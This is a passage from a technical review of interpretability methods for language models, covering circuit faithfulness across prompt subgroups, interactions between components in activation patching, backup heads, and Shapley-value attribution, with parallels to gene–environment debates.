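The replacement input can matter as much as the prompt. In the Python documentation task, 7 of the 10 worst pairs had the same replacement input, a function with an argument called "file". The circuit then predicted "file" even though the word did not appear in the original prompt. Grouping the results only by prompt would hide this pattern.

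The third circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. Its maximum divergence was only 5.31, and its top prediction matched the model's even in the 10 worst cases. These cases are also simple to explain, since an original year ending in 94 leaves few possible answers, while a replacement year ending in 01 allows nearly all of them.

A maximum is a poor summary on its own because it grows with the number of inputs tested. In a million independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest value is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. The IOI maximum was 5.6 standard deviations above its mean, so the tail is only slightly heavier than normal. High percentiles are more stable, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many inputs are needed to estimate them. With 1,282 random inputs, a researcher can be 95% confident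 that the 96th percentile of the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile.

The average was already poor in this experiment, partly because the replacement prompts could have different objects and places as well as different names, whereas the original IOI dataset changed only the names. The results refute the claim that the circuit behaves like the model on every prompt, but they don't contradict the circuit's high average score under other ablations.

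### Circuits for common and rare words

Differences between subgroups can also mislead. An automated method might find one circuit for rare words and another for common words even though the model uses the same mechanism for both. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such circuits reflect separate mechanisms in five Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

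Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whatever the words are. The researchers drew the words from four bands based on frequency in the training data, with 703 words in each band, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition mixed the bands, with common words appearing more often. They ran ACDC on three separate samples from each condition, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

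The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, this overlap was 0.366 for circuits from different frequency bands and 0.385 for circuits from separate samples of the same band. The difference was small in all five models, from 0.013 to 0.032, but statistically reliable. Frequency therefore affects which connections ACDC selects, but most of the variation also appears between samples from the same band.

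A transfer test measures how well a circuit extracted from one subgroup performs on another. The largest model's circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own band and 86% on the others, and the gap was two or three points in the other models too. If two bands needed different mechanisms, each circuit should do much worse on the other band's inputs.

These averages don't show an asymmetry between rare and common words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rare words keep more connections and include many of those in the circuits for common words. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why ACDC keeps more connections for rare words. Perhaps the same mechanism needs more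 computation for rare words, which would fit the finding that the models' predictions settled in later layers for those words.

In another test, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of connections that all five conditions shared, added connections from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the band that supplied the connections and by 73.3 on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% of the benefit transferred.

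The paper's description of the added connections as specific to one band can't be quite right, because the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuits, and the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test seems to have added every connection outside the core. The result is still good evidence that the circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about connections unique to one band.

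Finally, they took the residual stream at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In every model except the smallest, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

### Could these tests have missed a real difference?

A transfer test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model must either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while ablating MLP layers did the reverse.

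In all six models, the same procedure found a clear difference between the circuits for the two rules. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.789, and circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211. A circuit's accuracy was 99.9% on its own rule and 57.7% on the other, where guessing would give about 50%. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use mostly different components, but the control doesn't show that they would detect two that share most of their components and differ in a few details.

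The tests also have limited statistical power. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that they have an 80% chance of detecting is 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. All five models still showed a significant advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the results don't show exactly equal performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that resample ablation produced this small advantage, because it disappeared under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced accuracy so severely that the added connections gained less than half a point on any band, leaving almost nothing to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage in these models was larger than under resample ablation (4.8 to 6.9 points, compared with 1.6 to 2.8) but noisier. In the largest model,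 only 66% of the benefit transferred under mean ablation, compared with 97% under resample ablation.

These results suggest that most of the circuits' performance transfers between bands, though there may be a small amount of specialisation. A second experiment, in which the models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun, gave a similar result. The advantage on a circuit's own band was between 0.2 and 1.9 points and was significant in only one of the five models. But the asymmetry between rare and common words reversed in four of the five, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of word frequency.

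### Prompt families and shared components

Other experiments have found that differences between prompts correspond to differences inside the model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. They started with an attention head that attends from one word to another. They divided the residual stream at those words into the contributions of earlier components, then looked for a small set of contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending there. They called these contributions signals and repeated the process for any attention heads that produced them.

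The circuits fell into distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, they depended strongly on whether the name that appears once comes before the repeated name (ABBA) or after it (BABA). In Pythia-160M, they depended more on small changes of wording. The same heads often appeared in different clusters but received different signals, which Franco and colleagues interpret as evidence of distinct mechanisms for identifying the right name. They found a similar pattern across languages: the model reused components but often sent language-specific signals between them.

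A subgroup that matters in one model may be irrelevant in another, even on the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts automatically in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Llama model. In both, ABBA and BABA prompts shared a cluster despite their different name order, while passive sentences mostly formed a separate one. In Qwen, prompts with three people also separated from prompts with two.

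How much circuits overlap between examples also depends on the size of the components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models. Each circuit contained the 10% of components with the highest attributions, and a task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of its examples. These shared components typically made up 88.6% of an example's circuit. When they repeated the analysis with individual neurons inside the MLP layers, the figure was 3.9%.

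This consistency doesn't mean that the components are specialised for the task. Li and Subramani compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the average damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points for whole components but 29.4 points for neurons. Many components probably recur because the model needs them for almost any text. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers.

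In their experiments, changing the attribution method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same tasks had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that the first method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This is another reason not to infer a new mechanism from a new set of components.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the findings are compatible because the experiments divided the inputs differently. Changing how frequent the words are doesn't change the copying rule. Changing the order of the names changes where the model must look for the answer, so it is more likely to make the model use a different mechanism. A subgroup of errors differs from both because it is defined by the model's own output.

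The experiments also differed in what they compared. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated each connection between two components as either present or absent at all prompt positions. By this measure, a model could use the same connections for two prompts but send different signals through them, as Franco and colleagues report. Similarly, the same heads and MLP layers can recur across prompts while the active neurons inside those MLP layers change.

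Effects and mechanisms can also vary independently. A head that works the same way on every prompt and changes the logits by the same amount can still affect accuracy differently across subgroups. Two subgroups might also have equal ablation effects even though the mechanisms differ.

Researchers disagree about what would show that two mechanisms are distinct. Franco and colleagues rely on differences in the signals that cause heads to attend to particular words. Bayat Makou and colleagues object that this work includes no transfer test. Miller and colleagues found different recovery scores for the two name orders, which suggests that order matters for function, but they evaluated a single circuit on both orders. A better test would extract a separate circuit for each order, preserve only the signals in that circuit, and run it on the other order. If accuracy fell sharply, that would mean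 GPT-2 small needs different signals for different name orders. If accuracy hardly changed, the two sets of signals would be interchangeable, much like the different sets of connections that ACDC found for rare and common words.

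## Can the effects of single components be added together?

The effects of single components add up to their joint effect only if the interactions between the components are zero or happen to cancel. In the best-studied circuits, these interactions are often large. The sum of single effects is too small when components can substitute for each other, and too large when a step requires several components together. Averaging over inputs can hide both errors.

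### Either component or both

Suppose a model has two heads, c and d, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On half of the inputs, either head is enough to produce the right answer, as in a logical OR. On the other half, the model needs both heads, as in a logical AND. With neither head, it always fails.

| Inputs | Effect of ablating c | Effect of ablating d | Effect of ablating both | Interaction I(c, d) |
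|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the interaction, I(c, d) = E(c, d) − E(c) − E(d), which is positive when the joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects and negative when it is smaller. It also equals the change in either head's effect when the other head is ablated. On OR inputs, ablating c has no effect while d is intact but has an effect of 1 after d is ablated, so the interaction is +1.

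Over all inputs, the single effects add up exactly to the joint effect, but they don't in either subgroup. Each number in the bottom row is a correct average. The interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting mean effects, so its population value is also the average of its subgroup values: ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0. If every subgroup is additive, the population must be too, but we can't infer from an additive population that its subgroups are additive.

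Ablating c does nothing on half of the inputs and destroys performance on the rest, so 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 does not mean that the two heads each do half of the work independently. Whether the effects appear additive also depends on the mix of inputs. If OR inputs made up 80% of the population, each head would have an effect of 0.2, the joint effect would still be 1, and the interaction would be 0.6.

### Noising and denoising

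Heimersheim and Nanda use AND and OR to explain why noising and denoising can disagree about the same component. When a behavior needs both of two heads (AND), corrupting either one in a normal run (noising) breaks it, but restoring only one in a corrupted run (denoising) does not repair it, so only noising reveals the heads. When either head is enough (OR), only denoising reveals them, because restoring one head repairs the behavior, while corrupting one leaves the other to produce it.

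Vaidvanathan and colleagues turn this observation into a general formula. They borrow it from mediation analysis, a part of causal statistics that asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. In activation patching, the treatment is the change from a corrupted prompt a′ to the clean prompt a, and the intermediate variable is the output of a component M. Four runs are needed:

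- Y(a), the score on the clean prompt
- Y(a, M(a′)), the score on the clean prompt when M takes its corrupted value
- Y(a′, M(a)), the score on the corrupted prompt when M takes its clean value
- Y(a′), the score on the corrupted prompt.

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)). Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′). The gap between them is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

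INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′),

and so NIE = PIE + INT.

This equation is true by definition, so the substantive questions about networks are how large the interaction is and what it depends on. The names can be confusing because Judea Pearl, who introduced the term "natural indirect effect", used it for the quantity that denoising measures.

If the rest of the model consists only of d, the four scores for an OR are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Noising gives an effect of 0 and denoising an effect of 1, so INT is −1. For an AND, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and INT is +1. I(c, d) has the opposite sign in each case because it subtracts the effects in the opposite order. INT is a component's effect with the rest of the model clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted, whereas I(c, d) is c's effect with d ablated minus its effect with d intact. A negative INT and a positive I(c, d) can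 therefore both indicate redundancy.

Neither noising nor denoising gives the one true effect of a component. The pure effect is pure only in that everything else entering the stream at that point comes from the corrupted prompt. Later layers still respond to the restored value, in a run that may lack other information they need. Noising comes closer to measuring what the working model would lose without the component, which is the usual question.

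### Interaction as curvature

The size of the interaction depends on three things: how much the change of prompt alters the component's output, how much it alters the rest of the stream at the same point, and how sharply the score curves as the stream changes. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, and δ_B is the change in the rest of the stream, which is the component's bypass. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the stream. H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs.

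The proof starts from the component's effect, which is the slope of the score integrated along δ_M. As the bypass changes along δ_B, that slope changes by the second derivative integrated along δ_B. INT is the difference between the component's effects at the two ends of δ_B, so it equals the second derivative integrated along both δ_M and δ_B.

In a one-dimensional example, the score is 2z − 0.05z², where z is the value of the stream, so the second derivative is −0.1 everywhere. The stream is 0 on the corrupted prompt. The clean prompt adds 2 through the component and 3 through the bypass.

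| Run | Stream | Score |
|---|---|---|
| clean | 5 | 8.75 |
| clean, corrupted component | 3 | 5.55 |
| corrupted, clean component | 2 | 3.80 |
| corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Noising gives 8.75 − 5.55 = 3.2 and denoising gives 3.8. The interaction is −0.6, which equals 2 × (−0.1) × 3.

The formula also limits how large the interaction can be:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature in the parallelogram).

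If the two prompts are similar enough to halve both changes, the bound falls to a quarter of its size, provided the curvature stays the same. In a smooth model, the component's own effect would fall only to about half, so the interaction would also shrink relative to that effect. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

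The bound is only an upper limit, and the interaction can be zero even when the changes are large. This happens when the score is the sum of one part that depends only on the component and another that depends only on the bypass. The simplest case is a score that is linear in the stream. Transformers have several sources of curvature, including the softmax in attention, the activation functions in MLP layers, and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before it enters each layer.

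### Similar prompts and compiled models

The choice of contrasting prompt strongly affects how closely noising and denoising agree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by both methods. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Rank correlation between noising and denoising |
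|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three-name prompts | 0.509 |

The correlation was even lower in some larger models, at 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on Greater-Than. Some of this disagreement may involve heads whose effects are so close to zero that their order means little, but the differences among important heads are also large.

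Choosing similar prompts to keep interactions small can make noising miss relevant heads. Swapping the two names leaves one name repeated, so the heads that detect the repetition still receive much of the information they use. Noising with this contrast would leave all four induction heads outside the top 26, although one of them ranks second with three-name prompts. The swap barely disturbs this part of the circuit, which explains both the small interaction and the missing heads.

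Tests on artificial models can make interactions look rarer than they are. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding circuits because the correct circuit is known. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that 99 of 129 such models had interactions below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component and its bypass seldom affect the score jointly. A method that assumes additivity could therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

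### What the interaction hides in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, a head's noising effect often predicts its denoising effect poorly, and the two can differ in sign. All figures below are mean changes in logit difference, with replacements taken from three-name prompts.

| Head | Role | Noising effect | Denoising effect | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | +0.294 | +2.575 | −2.281 |
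| 9.6 | name mover | −0.473 | +1.085 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +1.214 | −0.021 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | induction | +1.082 | +0.020 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.249 | −1.614 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect in the model, but the interaction cancels 89% of it. For head 9.6, the interaction more than cancels the pure effect. Restoring the head to a corrupted run adds more than a logit, yet the working model does better without it. It ranks 142nd of 144 heads by noising, next to the two negative name movers.

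Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern. They help detect the repeated name or pass that information on, so restoring one head in this chain has almost no effect if the others still carry corrupted values. Disrupting one head in the working model causes a drop of more than one logit.

Ranking heads by either method alone would therefore give an incomplete circuit. The nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads all rank in the top 26 by noising, but only one of them, head 5.5, does so by denoising, ranking 19th. Four of the backup heads, which behave much like name movers, rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising.

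INT does not identify which other components are responsible, and different relationships can give it the same sign. For example, INT is positive for both induction head 5.5 and negative name mover 10.7. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 makes head 5.5 less helpful, but it makes head 10.7 less harmful, changing its effect from −1.25 to −0.62. AND fits the relationship between heads 8.6 and 5.5, but not the one between heads 8.6 and 10.7.

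### From pairs to larger sets

For a larger set of components, we have to add an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on. If C is the set,

E(C) = sum of E(c) over single components + sum of I(c, d) over pairs + sum of I(c, d, e) over triples + …

The interaction of three components is whatever remains of their joint effect after subtracting the single effects and the pairwise interactions:

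I(c, d, e) = E(c, d, e) − E(c, d) − E(c, e) − E(d, e) + E(c) + E(d) + E(e).

Testing every pair of components can still miss interactions among three or more. If any one of three heads can produce the right answer alone, ablating one or two of them has no effect, so all the single effects and pairwise interactions are zero. Ablating all three lowers the score by 1, and this entire effect is a three-way interaction. A set of 26 heads has 325 pairs but more than 67 million possible interactions of all sizes, which is too many to measure separately.

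Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while ablating only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers it by 4.75. Ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads help while the circuit is intact, since ablating only them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is ablated, ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups is −2.52, which means that ablating both lowers the logit difference by 2.52 less than the sum of their separate effects.

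This also affects how we interpret faithfulness. The loss of 1.44 is the joint effect of everything outside the circuit, measured while the circuit works. It does not describe what the heads outside the circuit do in general, because they push towards the wrong name when the circuit is missing.

The single effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to 5.66. That is 119% of their joint effect of 4.75 and 154% of the effect of ablating every head in the model, so the single effects cannot be shares of a total. Dividing the joint effect among the heads would require a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

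The sum for the whole circuit is only 19% higher than the joint effect, partly because two groups of interactions with much larger totals offset each other. The 36 pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, previous token or induction head all have negative interactions, which total about −3.5. The eight pairs that combine an S-inhibition head with a negative name mover all have positive interactions, which total about +2.6. A change in the prompts that weakened only one of these groups could make the sum much less accurate.

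Interactions can also reveal errors in an accepted account of a circuit. On the Greater-Than task, where the model predicts the last year of a war, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) described the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small as a chain in which each layer depends on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not depend on MLP 1. In a chain, ablating one layer removes part of the input to the next, so the interactions should be negative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions between MLP 0 and each of the next three layers, with values from −0.29 to −0.39.

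The effects of MLP 1 and MLP 2 did not simply add together. Ablating them separately lowered the score by 0.374 and 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. This interaction was +0.134 for MLP 2 and MLP 3. The chain therefore needs a correction, because MLP 2 seems to overlap in function with the layers on either side of it, so the model can partly do without any one of them. Both interactions were also positive under mean and resample ablation.

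### What gradients leave out

Attribution assumes that effects add, because the slope it uses comes from a single run and stays fixed however many components change. The attribution for two components is therefore always the sum of their separate attributions, even if the components interact strongly.

In the one-dimensional example, the slope at the clean run is 1.5. The attribution is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 for the component and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 for the bypass, or 7.5 in total. Exact noising gives 3.2 and 4.95, or 8.15 in total, while the joint effect is 8.75. Replacing gradients with exact noising therefore removes about half of the error. The remaining 0.6 is the interaction, which measuring one component at a time in the clean run cannot recover.

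The slope also depends on interactions, because its value changes with the state of every other component. For the OR inputs, let c and d be the two heads' activity, from 0 to 1, and let the score be c + d − cd. The slope with respect to c is 1 − d, which is zero when d is fully active. The same holds for d, so both heads receive an attribution of zero. For the AND inputs, the score is cd, so each head has a slope of 1 when the other is fully active, and the attributions add up to 2 instead of 1. Averaged over both kinds of input, the attributions again add up to 1.

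Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching throughout, so these are consequences of the mathematics, not results they measured. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by constructing a backup component that does nothing while the main component works and replaces it perfectly when it fails. In the intact model, the backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that never does anything, so no score based on these three measurements can distinguish the two.

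### Backup behaviour

Interpretability researchers knew about compensation well before they had a general theory of interactions. Wang and colleagues found the IOI backup heads in 2022. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of a language model compensate for an ablated attention layer, and they named this the Hydra effect. A component with a small ablation effect may therefore still contribute a lot, because other components can compensate for its loss.

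Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect in the intact model and again after removing a chosen group of main heads, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. The change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed group, so the method captures three-way and higher interactions without measuring them separately. It needs only about two sets of runs per candidate head.

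Their clearest result comes from zero-ablating heads of GPT-2 small on IOI prompts, where the intact model has a logit difference of 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The joint effect of all 11 heads is almost twice the sum of their single effects. The effects within each group look close to additive, so a researcher who tested the two groups separately would find little sign of this discrepancy. Nearly all of it comes from interactions between the groups. Removing all the backup heads has an effect of 0.30 when the name movers are intact and 1.02 when the name movers have also been removed.

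Gong and colleagues also tested whether ranking heads by this growth identifies the backup heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by chance. Ranking by growth gave 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablations and 0.650 for gradient attributions in the intact model. Measuring only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two states. Gradient attributions also improved, from 0.650 to 0.911, when heads were ranked by the change in attribution between the two states.

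This test favors methods that remove the name movers, because Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads that way. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads, using only attention patterns and direct contributions in the intact model. Growth scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablation scored 0.444. Removing other groups of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, produced a score of only about 0.40 on the original list, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. However, only four of the eight documented backups were among the eight heads with the most growth.

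Layer normalisation might explain part of the compensation. It divides the residual stream by its overall size, so removing one large contribution enlarges everything that remains. When Gong and colleagues held the divisor at its value in the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling is only a minor cause.

The documented backups also supply only about half of the compensation among attention heads. Ablating the three name movers raises the backups' direct contribution to the logit difference by 1.11 and that of the other 133 heads by 1.17. The negative name movers probably account for some of the 1.17. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the name movers changes the effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover, from −1.25 to +0.27. A model can evidently recover when some heads lower the right answer's score less, as well as when others raise it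 more.

The two papers disagree about individual backups. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' experiments, head 10.2 grew from +0.05 to +0.31 once the name movers were gone, and head 11.2 went from −0.36 to +0.24. But heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, which behave most like name movers, changed by less than 0.02. The negative INT of these three heads must therefore come mostly from other parts of the model. The same seems true of head 9.9, whose pairwise interactions with the eight backups total only 0.32, while its noising and denoising effects differ by 2.281.

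The choice of measure may explain the disagreement better than the choice of replacement values. Gong and colleagues measure growth over the model's whole vocabulary, and the direction that separates the two names accounts for less than 1% of each backup head's effect by this measure. A head's overall effect can therefore grow a great deal while its effect on the logit difference hardly grows. The backup heads clearly matter for the task as a group, since holding them at their outputs from the intact model after removing the name movers lowers the logit difference by a further 0.57.

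### Evidence for near-additivity

Many sets of components may still be close to additive. Gong and colleagues report that random sets of 11 heads were approximately additive, although they give no figures. This is unsurprising, because 11 heads drawn at random from 144 would contain about two members of the IOI circuit, and heads that barely affect the task have few opportunities to interact on it. The result suggests that additivity is common among unimportant heads, but researchers usually want to add up the effects of important ones.

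*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) found that interactions between pairs of influential MLP neurons were noisy and did not add up to a coherent correction, though in a related test the single effects in two of four models were too small for a reliable check. Results for neurons may not hold for larger components. Suppose two heads have an interaction of 0.5, and we divide each into ten equal parts. By the curvature formula, the interaction between a part of one head and a part of the other would be only about 0.005, which is easy to lose in noise. But there are 100 such pairs, and if their interactions have the same sign, they add up to 0.5.

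A small study of a newer model gives weak evidence both for and against adding effects together. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) zero-ablated one head and one MLP layer together in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on three pairs of IOI prompts. The interaction was 7%, 12% and 33% of the summed sizes of the single effects, which ranges from negligible to substantial. However, each figure comes from one pair of prompts and an arbitrary choice of head and MLP layer, and Khemais accepts that three cases are too few for a statistical conclusion.

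Testing additivity for a particular set of components is much easier than measuring every interaction within it. After ablating each component separately, a researcher needs only one more ablation, of the whole set, to compare the sum of the separate effects with the joint effect. If the single and joint runs use the same replacement values, she can compare the two on every prompt. The spread of the differences across prompts would then show the kind of cancellation that makes the mixture of OR and AND inputs look additive.

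## How can a joint effect be divided among interacting components?

When components interact, there may be no fact about how much of their joint effect belongs to each. Biologists and philosophers have debated this for genes and environment, and the same doubts apply to networks. The Shapley value still gives shares that add up to the joint effect, because it splits each interaction equally among the components involved. This is a reasonable way to divide a total, but the shares don't show what ablating a component will do, or whether two components duplicate or depend on each other.

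### Bricklayers and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argues that the causes of a single event have separate shares only if they act independently. He gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man only mixes mortar for the other to use, Lewontin thinks it makes no sense to work out their shares from the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall. Similarly, we can't say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

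The IOI circuit contains both additive and interacting effects. Two name movers each copy "Mary" into the residual stream, so we can add up what they write. An S-inhibition head helps mainly by steering the name movers away from "John", so its effect depends on them.

Geneticists often ask about variation in a population instead of about one individual. Analysis of variance splits each individual's deviation from the population mean into a genetic part, an environmental part, an interaction and a remainder. The genetic part is the average for the individual's genotype over the environments in which it occurs, minus the population mean.

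Lewontin objects that this average depends on how common each environment is. Suppose one strain of plant grows to 10 cm in cool fields and 20 cm in warm ones, while another grows to 6 cm and 24 cm. If the two kinds of field are equally common, both strains average 15 cm, and strain seems to make no difference. If 90% of fields are cool, the averages are 11 cm and 7.8 cm, although each strain responds to temperature as before. The parts of the variance are also not separable, because removing one source of variation can increase the total. When both strains and both kinds of field are equally common, the variance in height is 53 cm², but planting only the second strain, which removes all genetic variation, raises it to 81 cm².

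The mix of environments doesn't matter if the effects are additive, meaning that the difference between the strains is the same in every environment. Otherwise, Lewontin wants researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. He rejects dividing an effect into shares when its causes interact, and he rejects analysis of variance as a substitute, but he doesn't object to measuring what one change does under stated conditions. Nobody can fill in the table for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Interpretability researchers can fill in a similar table, at least for a few components, by running the same prompt under every combination of ablations.

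### Contribution and difference

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010; first published in 1988) compares genes and environment acting on a corn plant with gravity and electricity acting on a particle. Suppose gravity accelerates the particle by 3 units and electricity by 2 in the same direction. Gravity contributes 3 of the 5 units, and removing it would lower the acceleration by 3, so its contribution equals the difference it makes. A corn plant's height can't be divided this way, because the plant needs both genes and an environment to grow at all. We can still ask whether changing the strain or the fertiliser makes more difference in a particular field, but we can't say how many centimetres the genes contributed to one plant. Sober concludes that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways.

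Heads' direct contributions to the final logits add up as long as the divisor in layer normalisation stays fixed, so each head has a share of the sum, as with Sober's forces. A head's total effect also includes the changes it causes in later heads, and this part is more like the corn plant example.

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, thinks one definition can cover both cases. He defines a cause's strength as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level with a stated alternative, keeping background conditions as similar as possible. An ablation effect is calculated the same way, with the replacement value as the alternative.

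Northcott sees no need for the strengths of separate causes to add up to the total effect. A corn plant 145 cm tall would have a height of zero if either its genes or its environment were absent, so each has a strength of 145 cm. Because these strengths sum to 290 cm, one might want to credit each cause with half the plant's height. Northcott replies that the strength of the two together is also 145 cm, so no calculation ever exceeds the total effect.

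When a cause has a backup, Sprenger specifies what the backup does in the alternative being compared. In his assassin example, Holmes shoots Moriarty while Watson stands ready to fire. Holmes's shot has a causal strength of 1 compared with nobody shooting and 0 compared with Watson shooting instead.

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, also defends comparisons for a single plant. In his invented data, a genetically modified plant with expensive fertiliser grows to 85 units. It would have grown to 55 with average fertiliser and to 80 if it had been a normal breed. Relative to those alternatives, the fertiliser is therefore responsible for 30 units and the breed for 5. If the alternatives were instead no environment and no genes, the two effects would be equal. Northcott therefore allows more comparisons than Lewontin does, but each gives a difference relative to a particular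 alternative, not a portion of a whole.

### The Shapley value

Some claims do require dividing a joint effect among components, such as the claim that an attention head supplies 8% of a model's performance. In 1952 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a team earns among its members. To apply it to a network, we treat the components as the team and the model's score as the earnings.

Let N be a set of n components, and let v(S) be the mean score when the components in S are intact and the rest of N is ablated. The amount to divide is v(N) − v(∅), the joint effect of ablating all of N. Imagine starting with every component in N ablated and restoring them one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component c is the average rise in the score when c returns, over all possible orders:

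φ(c) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {c}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain c, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracketed term is the proportion of orders in which exactly the components in S come before c.

Shapley proved that only one rule has all of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every set of the others get equal shares.
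- Null component: a component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each share is the same weighted sum of the shares for those scores.

Efficiency follows from cancellation. If we restore c, then d, then e, the three rises are

[v(c) − v(∅)] + [v(c, d) − v(c)] + [v(c, d, e) − v(c, d)] = v(c, d, e) − v(∅).

Every other order gives the same total, so the averages also add up to it.

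The four properties also determine how the rule treats interactions. A joint effect is the sum of single effects, pairwise interactions, three-way interactions and so on. Take the interaction between c and d by itself. The two components have interchangeable roles in it and no other component matters, so the first three properties require c and d to get half each. By the same reasoning, each member of a three-way interaction gets a third. Linearity lets us add up the pieces:

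φ(c) = E(c) + ½ × (sum of pairwise interactions that include c) + ⅓ × (sum of three-way interactions that include c) + …

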